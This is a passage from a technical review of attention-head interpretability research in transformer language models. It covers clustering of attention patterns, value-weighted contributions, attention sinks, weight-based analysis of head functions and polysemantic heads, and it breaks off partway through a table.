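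Describing the patterns as graphs gives different groups. In *The Topological BERT* (2022), Perez and Reinauer turned each pattern into a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights as links. They added the links from strongest to weakest and recorded when separate pieces joined and when loops appeared. They also labelled the patterns by hand with Kovaleva and colleagues' classes. When they plotted the graphs of all 144 heads for a sentence, the classes were scattered across the plot.

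One reason may be that the graphs ignore word order. If every token attends to the one before it, the strong links form a chain, and if every token attends to SEP, they form a star. When the links are equally strong, both graphs join up at the same strength and in the same number of steps, so the record of joining is identical even though the chain appears as a diagonal line in the attention map and the star as a vertical one.

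Many of the same heads still clustered together when the sentence changed. One cluster contained 23 heads on the first sentence, and 20 of them were also in the matching cluster of 30 heads on the second. Chance would give about five. Perez and Reinauer found no visible pattern shared by the heads in this cluster, so heads may behave consistently in ways that the five visual classes don't capture.

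### How AP-MAE learns from 72 million patterns

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used far more data in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They built AP-MAE (Attention Pattern – Masked Autoencoder), a neural network that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of attention patterns. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) had already used a related network to cluster attention patterns in image models, after a plot made without one did not separate the patterns.

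The method has five steps:

1. **Collecting patterns.** Katzy and colleagues gave Java files to StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. Each input was exactly 256 tokens long and had a gap for the model to fill. They kept only cases that the model got right and used a quarter of the heads in each layer.
2. **Logarithmic scaling.** They replaced each weight with its natural logarithm. Weights of 0.9, 0.009 and 0.0009 become about −0.1, −4.7 and −7.0, so the difference between the two small weights is no longer negligible. Without this step, a few tokens with very large weights dominate the training error. A version trained on unscaled weights produced corrupted reconstructions.
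3. **Masking and reconstruction.** They cut each 256 × 256 pattern into squares of 32 × 32 cells. Since StarCoder2 can't attend to later tokens, only 36 of the 64 squares contain any weights. AP-MAE sees half of the squares and learns to predict the rest. They trained one AP-MAE for each StarCoder2 model, on 72 million patterns.
4. **Encoding.** The trained network summarises a complete pattern as a vector of 512 numbers.
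5. **Clustering.** For each head separately, a program called UMAP reduces the vectors to eight numbers while trying to keep similar patterns close together. Another program, HDBSCAN, then looks for dense groups. It decides how many clusters there are and can leave unusual patterns out.

Katzy and colleagues clustered attention patterns from 10,000 inputs for each of 11 tasks. Ten tasks involved filling gaps in Java code, such as variable names, numbers, operators, closing brackets and line endings, and one used random tokens. The largest model, which has 1,920 heads, produced 211 million patterns. Clustering them all together would have taken too much computation, so the researchers clustered each head's patterns separately, about 110,000 per head.

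An AP-MAE trained on one model's attention patterns can partly reconstruct another's, because inputs of equal length always produce patterns with the same dimensions. The average error was 0.0071 to 0.0076 when the training and test patterns came from the same model. It rose to at most 0.0078 when one set came from each of the two smaller models, and to 0.0093 to 0.0101, roughly a third higher than within the same model, when only one set came from the largest model.

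Katzy and colleagues call the loss of quality minimal because most of these errors lie within one standard deviation of each other. That standard deviation measures how much single patterns vary, so it is little use for judging whether a difference between averages is small. All three models also belong to one family, so the test doesn't show that AP-MAE would work on an unrelated model.

### What the clusters contain

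Some clusters contained familiar diagonals and vertical lines. Others contained patterns made of squares, which Katzy and colleagues believe nobody had documented before. The method grouped patterns together even when their diagonal lines were in different positions, which is useful because a repeated phrase can occur anywhere in a file. However, it separated similar squares of different sizes. The researchers attribute this to the network encoding a whole picture instead of combining smaller shapes.

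Most heads in the 3-billion-parameter model had only a few clusters. Many in the 7-billion-parameter model had more, especially in later layers. The largest model had fewer highly varied heads than the middle one, so the three models don't show a clear trend, although Katzy and colleagues describe variety as growing with model size. The number of clusters also depends on HDBSCAN's settings, so it isn't simply a count of a head's behaviours.

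On random tokens, few recognisable structures appeared and the squares were absent. Katzy and colleagues suggest that squares may indicate meaningful computation. A simpler possibility is that the squares follow lines or blocks of code, which random tokens don't have. The control shows that the squares depend on the input, but not that the model uses them.

### Predicting mistakes and removing heads

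Katzy and colleagues next tried to predict from the clusters whether StarCoder2 had filled a gap correctly. For each task, they trained a classifier based on decision trees, using only each head's cluster number as input. Half of StarCoder2's answers were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was between 55% and 60% for variable names, text strings and true-or-false values, and just over 70% for line endings in the largest model. So the patterns contain some information about mistakes, but not much for most tasks. The paper doesn't compare the classifier with a simpler predictor, the probability that StarCoder2 assigns to its own answer.

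The researchers used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that led to it, to find which heads the classifier relied on. A few heads accounted for most of the result, and they differed between tasks. The researchers then zeroed the outputs of heads with the highest SHAP values (associated with correct answers), the lowest values (associated with mistakes) or values near zero, and of randomly chosen heads. Each test used 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. The researchers reported the number of mistakes corrected minus the number of correct answers lost.

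The paper's abstract reports an accuracy gain of 13.6% but doesn't define it. The largest net gain in the results is 271 out of 2,000 completions (13.55%), for line endings in the largest model. The figure therefore appears to be an increase of 13.6 percentage points, from 50% to 63.6%, on a test set chosen so that the model initially got half the answers wrong.

The gain could disappear in ordinary use. If zeroing corrected 371 of the 1,000 wrong completions and spoiled 100 of the 1,000 correct ones, the net gain would be the same 271. But if the model normally gets 80% right, 1,000 ordinary completions include only 200 wrong ones and 800 correct ones. At the same rates, zeroing would correct about 74 and spoil 80, for a net loss of about six.

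The line-ending task may also be unusually easy to improve on. If a line ending is always the right answer, any change that makes the model predict line endings more often will correct mistakes, even if it doesn't help the model judge where a line should end. For text strings, where the right answers vary, the best net gain was 112. Both figures are the best from many combinations of models and numbers of heads, so some of the gain may be luck.

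Removing a few of the heads with the highest or lowest SHAP values improved the results. This is surprising for the heads with high values, because their patterns were associated with correct answers. SHAP values explain the classifier's predictions, and a head whose pattern helps predict a mistake may not have caused it.

When the researchers removed too many of the selected heads, every correct answer became wrong and no mistake became right. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened for text strings after they removed 200 heads with high values or 100 with low values. For line endings, it happened after they removed 400 with high values or 200 with low values. Removing random heads or heads with values near zero caused a gradual decline, which is good evidence that the selected heads matter more than most. Katzy and colleagues suggest that the collapse comes when the last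 of several competing mechanisms for the task fails, but they say this needs more research.

### Labelled classes and discovered clusters

Clustering can find unexpected shapes, but people still have to name them. Katzy and colleagues compare one cluster to induction heads because of its diagonal bands, although its strongest weights are on the few preceding tokens. AP-MAE receives only the attention weights, so it can't detect whether the attended token followed an earlier copy of the current one, or whether a vertical line falls on a rare word, a line break or an attention sink.

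When each head's attention patterns are clustered separately, cluster 3 of one head has no particular relation to cluster 3 of another, so the results don't show what share of heads have a given pattern. Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier can estimate such shares because it uses the same five classes for every head.

Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier and AP-MAE label a head's pattern on one input, while Yang and colleagues and Guan and colleagues average over many inputs and label the head itself. Like an average pattern score, a label based on averages can hide variation in a head's behavior across inputs.

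Engineers face the same choice when they speed up models by computing only part of each attention pattern. *MInference 1.0* (2024) uses a reference example to assign each head a shape in advance, while *FlexPrefill* (2025) chooses a shape for each head on every input. According to *FAST-Prefill* (2026), FlexPrefill computes full attention for the last block of tokens, then uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to decide whether vertical and diagonal lines approximate the pattern well enough. Some heads that fail this check still show such lines, so the label describes which approximation to use more than what the pattern looks like.

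Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, trained convolutional networks to classify passages of text from the attention patterns of Pythia models, combining the patterns of all heads in each layer. They studied memorisation, and counted a passage as memorised if a model given its first 32 tokens reproduced the next 32 exactly. They tested 54 schemes for categorising the passages, reasoning that the networks should be able to distinguish categories that reflect different uses of attention. An existing scheme with four classes scored 64.7% on its worst class, and a new scheme with three classes scored 89.0%. The new classes are passages not memorised, memorised passages the model could largely guess from their beginning, and other memorised passages.

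Having fewer classes makes the task easier, but the new scheme still performed better after Dentan and colleagues adjusted for this. Part of its success may come from how it defines the guessable class, which includes passages whose endings largely follow from their beginnings. These passages are often repetitive, and repetition produces diagonal lines in attention patterns. A low score doesn't prove that two categories use the same mechanism, since combining the heads may erase a difference between them.

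Other classifiers use attention to detect false or unsupported answers. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on graphs that combine attention with other activity inside the model. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) uses a simpler classifier that selects the most useful heads. No head was selected on all four datasets, which suggests that heads useful for spotting mistakes on one kind of question may not be useful on another. The three model families also had no selected head in common, but this means little because head numbers don't correspond between models.

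AP-MAE was trained on 256 tokens and Dentan and colleagues' networks use 64, so neither can show a head attending to something a thousand tokens earlier. Katzy and colleagues chose a fixed length to make patterns comparable and say future work should vary it. Shrinking longer patterns to fit wouldn't solve the problem, because each cell would then cover several tokens. In a 1,024-token pattern shrunk to 256 × 256 cells, each cell would combine four tokens in each direction, and a program could no longer reliably distinguish attention to the current token from attention to the previous one.

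## What attention weights leave out: value sizes, sinks and head outputs

A head's output depends on the size of each token's value vector as well as on its attention weight. A token with a very small value vector adds almost nothing to the output, even if it receives nearly all of the head's attention. Pattern scores and classifiers built on attention patterns still treat that large weight as a strong connection between two tokens.

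### Weight times value

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured token j's contribution to a head's output by the length of a_ij f(x_j), where a_ij is the attention weight and f(x_j) is the vector the OV circuit produces from the token. Earlier studies had used a_ij alone.

Suppose a head gives SEP a weight of 0.9 and "saw" a weight of 0.1. If f is (0.3, 0.4) for SEP, its length is 0.5, and SEP contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If f is (−8, 6) for "saw", its length is 10, and "saw" contributes a vector of length 0.1 × 10 = 1. So "saw" contributes more than twice as much as SEP, even though it has a ninth of SEP's weight.

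A token with weight 0.1 contributes more than one with weight 0.9 only if its vector is more than nine times as long. That is rare in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues found that vector lengths within a head typically range from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average, although in the head with the most variable lengths, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. When the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the token with the lower weight contributes more if its vector is just over 1.5 times as long, which is within the typical range.

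In the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues used, CLS, SEP, commas and full stops received large weights but generally contributed little. For SEP, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to get the shortest vectors from it. The correlation was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

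Rare words had longer vectors than common ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length. Attention weights had almost no correlation with frequency rank (0.06). BERT therefore emphasises rare words even in heads that would not be labelled "rare-word heads" based on their attention patterns.

Translation can be used as an independent check, because people can say which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English system five times and used its attention to guess these matches. Averaged over all layers, the error rate was 68.5% with attention weights and 60.4% with contributions. In the best layer, the rates were 29.8% and 25.0%.

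The length of a token's contribution is still an imperfect measure of the information it carries. Two long contributions can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and later layers may not use a long vector's direction. BERT also adds the same fixed vector to every token's value vector. Because the attention weights sum to 1, this addition has the same effect on the head's output wherever the head attends, but it still affects the length measured for each token.

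### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the part of the attention pattern that has no effect on the head's output. If some value vectors are zero or linear combinations of others, different sets of weights produce the same output. Removing the part with no effect leaves the set with the smallest sum of squares, called effective attention.

For example, suppose the tokens SEP, "saw" and "dog" have one-number values of 0, 2 and 1, and attention weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The head's output is 0.2. The effective weights are 0, 0.08 and 0.04, which give the same output. SEP's weight falls to 0, as intended, but "dog" now has a positive weight even though its attention weight was 0. Effective attention therefore shows which tokens could account for the output, and these may differ from the tokens the head used. Effective weights can also be negative and need not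 sum to 1.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, ran Kovaleva and colleagues' pattern classifier on raw and effective attention, using 1,000 patterns per task from fine-tuned BERT models. The table gives the estimated shares in per cent, with raw attention first.

| Task | Vertical | Diagonal | Vertical plus diagonal | Block | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
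| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 31.8 → 13.0 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 14.9 → 3.6 | 3.4 → 25.5 | 39.8 → 40.4 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 35.5 → 13.6 | 8.2 → 10.3 | 1.8 → 0.6 | 4.0 → 36.0 | 50.4 → 39.4 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 17.6 → 14.6 | 6.1 → 11.5 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 38.5 → 33.8 | 37.8 → 39.4 |

On the two tasks with sentence pairs, more than half of the vertical patterns disappear, which fits the small contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues measured for SEP. Sun and Marasović interpret the rise in block patterns as a sign that effective attention brings out features relevant to the task. But the rise could also come from how BERT marks sentences. BERT adds the same marker vector to every token of a sentence, which makes the tokens' value vectors more alike, and effective attention spreads weight over tokens with similar values, as it did with "dog".

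The classifier is also not very reliable here. It learned from raw attention patterns, and effective attention can look quite different. It labels over a third of the SST-2 patterns as block, a class defined for sentence pairs, although each SST-2 input is a single sentence. Even on raw attention, it labels 39.8% of the MRPC patterns as heterogeneous, while Kovaleva and colleagues estimated 32% with their own fine-tuned copy of BERT.

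Kobayashi and colleagues found that CLS contributes little, while Sun and Marasović found that it keeps its weight under effective attention. These findings can both be right, because effective attention removes only weights that don't affect the head's output, so a token whose value vector is very short but unlike the others keeps its full weight. The models also differed, since Sun and Marasović had fine-tuned theirs on tasks where the answer is read from CLS.

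### From attended positions back to words

A position that contributes a lot to a head's output may not be contributing information about the word there, because earlier layers have already mixed in other words. In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) measured how much each input word affects a head's output. They calculated how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's initial vector, then scaled the responses to sum to 1 over the input. They used 1,800 texts of at most 64 tokens. Raw and effective attention should coincide at that length, because a BERT head's value vectors have 64 entries.

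When Pascual and colleagues measured responses to the head's immediate inputs instead, the results closely matched the attention weights, with a correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads. They count this as validation of their method, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the weights stay fixed, the response to a change in x_j is proportional to a_ij however short f(x_j) is, so the method, like attention weights, ignores the length of f(x_j). Kobayashi and colleagues make the same objection.

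The match between attention weights and contributions weakens with depth when contributions are traced back to the input words. After four layers the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. Pascual and colleagues also redrew examples of Kovaleva and colleagues' five classes using input contributions. Vertical and diagonal patterns largely turned into something like heterogeneous ones, although nearby words still tended to contribute most. Block patterns survived up to layer 4, which suggests that until then BERT mixes words mainly within each sentence. A label such as "previous-token head" therefore identifies the position a head reads from, but in a late layer that position holds a blend of much of the text.

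Pascual and colleagues conclude that BERT stores general context at SEP and that heads with vertical patterns collect it from there. This and the finding that SEP contributes little can both be true, because Pascual and colleagues measure contributions as shares of a head's output, which sum to 1 however small the output is. A head that attends to SEP could output a tiny vector whose contents come from the whole text.

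### Why heads rest on SEP or the first token

Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to a special token when the head's function does not apply. Researchers now usually call this the no-op hypothesis. For this mechanism to work, the token needs a very short value vector, so that the head adds almost nothing, and every position must be able to attend to the token. Every BERT input contains SEP, and in a generative model the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. Researchers call a token that receives attention in this way an attention sink.

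Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out how short the sink's value vector must be. If the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the weight, no value vector is longer than V and the head's output is no longer than δ, then

$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

If a head puts 0.9 of its attention weight on the sink, the other tokens' value vectors have length at most V, and the head's output has length at most 0.05V, then the sink's value vector can have length at most V/6.

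Several results from 2025 and 2026 support the hypothesis for generative models. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which a model must act only when a trigger appears. It proves that any one-layer softmax model that solves this task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on a fixed token at every position without the trigger. The proof covers only this task and a single layer, so it doesn't explain every sink in a large model.

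Adding 1 to the softmax denominator tests more directly whether heads need the first token's content, because the weights can then sum to less than 1 and a head can stay inactive without a sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), this change reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. If heads needed the token's content, they should have kept attending to it.

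*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) tests heads that give the first token more than 0.75 of their attention by setting that token's value vector to zero in those heads. Unlike deleting the heads, this still lets them act on other tokens. The paper concludes that the first token's value vector carries no useful information in such heads.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks keep tokens' vectors from becoming too similar to be useful. This can happen after many layers because each layer mixes information between tokens. Heads that are mostly inactive because they attend to the first token slow this mixing. If so, sinks should be more common in larger models and in those trained on longer texts. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on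 average is 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. The researchers also trained small models and found almost no sinks in those trained on texts of 128 tokens, but many in those trained on longer texts.

In another experiment, the effect of changing one word in a prompt for Google's Gemma 7B spread much further through the model when the start token was removed. This is less convincing, because removing the token may simply break the model. In a small model always trained with a start token, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

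### When a label describes the resting state

One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. Barbero and colleagues plotted the value vectors for an example text and found that the start token had the shortest and the apostrophe the longest.

On a page of 1,000 tokens with ten apostrophes, this head would attend mainly to the start token from about 990 positions. Its average weight on that token could be close to 0.99 and its previous-token score would be about 0.01, so a pattern score would make it a sink head. That label would describe the attention weights accurately but omit the only thing the head is known to do. BERT's head 8-10 has the same problem on a text with few grammatical objects, because most other words attend to SEP. The 73% of BERT heads that Pande and colleagues labelled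 as delimiter heads may include many such cases.

A head's label can also depend on the test text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* describes a head in Llama 2-7B, first documented in 2024, that attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text but has varied attention patterns on computer code. A researcher who tested only Wikipedia might call it a sink head and delete it as useless. Averaging the lengths of contributions instead of the weights would give more influence to the positions where a head is active, but only if the test text includes such positions.

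Some sinks also affect the head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the value vector at the sink is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. Suppose the sink gets 0.8 of the attention. If its vector is ten times shorter, it contributes 0.08 of a normal vector's length, and the remaining tokens can contribute up to 0.2. If its vector is three times shorter, it contributes 0.27, more than all the other tokens together. The paper also finds that sink vectors point slightly away from the other value vectors, so attending to the sink may subtract something the other tokens share.

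Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink with similar attention patterns in image models. In what they call a no-op sink, the value vector is less than a fifth of the normal length. In a broadcast sink, it has normal length, and every position that attends to the sink receives nearly the same addition. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero barely changed the model's final representations, but doing the same to a broadcast sink changed them substantially. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image made much less difference than setting it to zero, so most of what the sink adds seems to be the same for every image.

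Pascual and colleagues view SEP as a store of context, which would make it a broadcast sink, but its short vectors in BERT suggest that attending to it is a no-op. Fesser and colleagues tested only image models, so it is unclear how common broadcast sinks are in language models.

### What a positional head can pass on

Readers can overestimate a head's activity from a sink label and underestimate the information it carries from a positional label. In *EXBERT*, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) built a tool that takes a head's output at one word and finds the 50 most similar outputs in an annotated text. They tried it on BERT's head 2-0 (counting from zero) at the word "of" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city", using *The Wizard of Oz* as the reference text.

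In all 50 matches the head attended to the next word, so its pattern is purely positional. But the matched words, like "of", tended to be prepositions, and the words after them were often possessives such as "his" or "its". The head's output must therefore carry something about the attended word that is related to its grammar. If it carried only position, the outputs would be equally similar everywhere and the matches would be a random mix of words.

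The head always attends to the next word, so its output at "of" came from "her", and the search picked out possessives for that reason. The prepositions may appear in the results only because possessives often follow them. Hoover and colleagues' further claim, that the head has learned to look for possessives after prepositions, doesn't fit this fixed pattern. The example uses one word and one book, but it shows that a head with a positional pattern can carry more than positional information.

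### Reading operations from the weights

Researchers can also study what a head writes without running the model. They multiply the input vector of every token in the vocabulary by the head's OV matrix and then by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. The result is a matrix M with a row and a column for each token. The entry in row s and column t estimates how much the head raises the logit of t when it attends to s.

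Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of M to test for copying. When multiplying a vector by a matrix only scales the vector, the scaling factor, which can be negative, is an eigenvalue of the matrix. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to a certain mixture of tokens makes that same mixture more likely. The copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a score near 1 suggests copying.

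The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries of M, which give each token's effect on its own logit. But a high score doesn't guarantee that every token raises its own logit. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and M has the rows (4, 2) and (−3, −1). The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is 1, the maximum, yet the second diagonal entry is −1, so attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit.

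*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces MAPS, a method that tests heads for many operations besides copying. For "country to capital", it takes pairs such as France and Paris and counts how often the capital is among the top entries, usually 10 or 25, in the country's row. A head is classified as performing the operation if it succeeds on at least 15% of the pairs. Elhelo and Geva tested 20 such relations in six models.

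They checked the scores against what heads write when the model reads sentences like "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.36 for giving a word's last letter. They then removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for a relation from Pythia 12B. For capitals, this cut accuracy from 97% to zero and hardly changed accuracy on control tasks, while removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. For copying names, accuracy fell from 100% to 24%, and removing random heads had no effect.

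MAPS matches labels from attention patterns where both involve copying. It found all the heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had identified as copying names or suppressing them. An induction head should also score well for copying, but neither MAPS nor the eigenvalue test distinguishes it from other copying heads, because M doesn't depend on where a head attends.

For the same reason, MAPS can't identify positional heads, delimiter heads or sinks. A previous-token head may pass the identity of the preceding token to later layers in a form that doesn't correspond to any output token. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that their method misses positional features and covers early layers poorly. They asked GPT-4o to describe the strongest entries in M for each head of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. It found a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads per layer in the middle and upper layers, but in only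 20% to 60% in the early and last layers.

MAPS can suggest what a head does even if the head was inactive on every text a researcher tried. In GPT-2 small, it found 25 heads that copy or suppress names or map countries to capitals, in addition to those already known. Elhelo and Geva suggest that these heads may serve related tasks. M shows only what the heads would write if they attended to a name or a country. Finding out when they do requires running the model on varied text.

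## How a labelled head behaves across a whole corpus

A label can accurately describe a head on the texts where researchers first noticed it but omit most of what the head does. To find out how much it omits, researchers run the model on a corpus (a large collection of ordinary text) and compare the label with everything the head does there.

### Precision and coverage

Precision is the share of cases in which the head is clearly active and the label fits. Coverage is the share of the head's total activity that the label accounts for, measured by attention or by effect on the output.

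Suppose an imaginary "induction head" is active at 1,000 positions in a corpus. A researcher checks the 50 positions where it affects the output most and finds induction at 45 of them, so the label's precision there is 90%. These 50 positions produce 30% of the head's total effect. Induction occurs at 190 of the other 950 positions, or 20%. If the effect is spread evenly within each group, the label covers 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, or 41%, of the head's total effect. Its precision over all 1,000 positions is 23.5%.

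Tools for inspecting heads usually show the strongest examples first, which favours the 90% figure. Precision and coverage don't measure whether the head acts every time the label predicts it will.

### How much attention one label covers

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured coverage for all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each from four novels. Oskin set aside the attention that went to sinks, about 60% of the total, and assigned the rest to twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to an induction target or to a content word at least 65 tokens back.

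In the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of this remaining attention. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. The previous token was the top operation for 214 heads. Labelling each head by its highest share would make all 214 previous-token heads, although at least 195 of them are diffuse.

Coverage also depends on how finely a researcher divides the operations. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local heads. The most common top operation, attention to distant content words, is very broad and doesn't specify why a head attends to one distant word rather than another.

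A head can give a target far more attention than is average for its distance and still put only a small share of its total attention there. Head 19.8 gave induction targets 5.3 times its average attention at the same distance, and 20.5 times when the last two tokens matched instead of one, but these targets received about 9% of its attention. In head 18.0, the clearest case among the 13 heads that Oskin examined closely, they received 51%. Oskin did not ablate any heads to measure their effects, so these figures describe only attention.

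### Literal and fuzzy induction

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study four kinds of head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. Their induction score is the average weight a head gives to literal induction targets in ordinary text, whereas the usual score uses repeated random tokens. They found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers also match text that is similar but not identical.

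In a poem, one middle-layer head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not appeared before, so this can't be literal induction. To find out what the head was matching, Luger and colleagues broke its attention score down into features. Researchers obtain features by training a separate network to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many entries respond to something a person can name.

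The strongest pair of features linked an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head's QK circuit was matching sounds instead of tokens. The OV circuit then copied the line break, making it more likely as the next token, just as in literal induction. Other matches involved translations, antonyms, family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle", and the first items of two lists.

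The induction score, like the random-token scores, does not count these looser matches. The head finder that Lin and Chanin describe on Neuronpedia ranks heads by a similar average. Their example head, in Qwen3.5-0.8B, does literal induction on repeated mentions of the species *Glenea anticepunctata*. A head that mostly matches by sound or meaning could rank low even though it uses the same copying step.

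Oskin's results suggest that looser matching also matters in Mistral-7B. A group of 16 heads copied what had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Oskin compared the occurrence they copied from with the one selected by a rule that looks for the best match in preceding tokens. When only the heads' occurrence gave the model's prediction, it shared no preceding token with the current text about 80% of the time. For example, the heads completed "said the" with "sergeant" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. However, cases where the rule fails will tend to have little overlap, and Oskin didn't measure how often other earlier occurrences of the token also lack overlap.

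### A head with three behaviours

A polysemantic head has several unrelated behaviours on different inputs. AP-MAE's clusters only hinted that such heads exist.

Luger and colleagues found a clearer case in an early-layer head that earlier work had linked to line width. It attends from one line break to a previous one and helps the model count the characters in a line. On ordinary text, it also connects the two parts of years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits. In "1776", for example, it attends from "776" to "1". It also links the pieces of split words, for instance from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples that the researchers looked at.

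Different-looking tokens can have similar vectors inside a head, so what appear to be three behaviours might be one. To check this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the token pairs where its output was largest. They plotted each type of vector using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. All three plots showed separate clusters for years, words and line breaks. They treat such plots as hints, because a direction in which the vectors vary a lot may not affect attention.

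This head could look like a previous-token head in a history book full of dates, because the two halves of a year are adjacent, and like a delimiter head in a text with many short lines.

Even the description "links split years" is slightly too broad. When Luger and colleagues changed the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The examples they had inspected did not show this limit. A label can therefore fit every case in which a head is active and still predict activity where there is little.

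Ablation alone can't separate the behaviours of a head that has several. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing the head disrupts all of them at once, so the damage shows that the head matters but not which behaviour was responsible. Luger and colleagues propose a stricter test, which they have not run, of building three heads with one behaviour each and checking whether together they reproduce the original.

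### One broad behaviour or many narrow ones

Earlier work had found a head that helps Claude Haiku 3.5 answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option. None of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. The principal component plots formed one continuous cloud, so they didn't show whether the head has one behaviour or several.

Luger and colleagues then broke down the head's attention on a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. Each time, the QK circuit linked a position where the model was about to produce relevant content with content that the model had marked as relevant, and the OV circuit copied that content. The features involved were different in each text.

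To test whether these were versions of one behaviour, the researchers passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These features point in almost unrelated directions before the key weights bring them together. In the line-width head, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

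Luger and colleagues therefore guess that the answer-selection head is monosemantic (it has one behaviour) and that "answer selection" is too narrow a name for it. They are not fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and "copies relevant content" is too vague to test on the rest. Almost any copied word can count as relevant afterwards, which makes high coverage easier to claim.

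### Clean sentences and messy text

Another middle-layer head attends between places, people and teams. In one example from natural text, it attended from the basketball team "Knicks" to the player "Kidd", but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. Luger and colleagues suspected the head detects items that don't belong together.

Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they "are all cities in" a country, though one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own, compared with about 20% if attention among the five were random. The head's query and key weights explain the result. Before these weights are applied, a country and its own cities have similar vectors in the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite.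 Afterwards, the similarity is −0.47 for a country's own cities and about zero for others. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

The label fits natural text much less well. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. The researchers think they have found only part of what the head does with places.

In one puzzling example, from a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the position of the "a", so the later head was responding to information that a reader could not see in the token. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. But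 substituting 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27, so most of them also reduced the weight by over two-thirds. Being a different country from Zambia therefore explains only part of the 0.87.

All these case studies come from one model, and Luger and colleagues chose the line-width head partly because its behaviours separated cleanly. The results therefore can't show how common each kind of head is. They also examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they would miss a head that attends to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind when it isn't.

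### Sorting the tokens that depend on a head

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used automatic rules to classify all 16 heads of a two-layer model without feed-forward networks. For each head, they replaced its output with its average, ran the model on 100,000 text samples and collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most.

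A program then tested each token for four patterns in a fixed order and stopped at the first match:

| Pattern | Example | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | A phrase repeats and continues as before | The next token completes the repeat, and the most attended token fits the induction mechanism |
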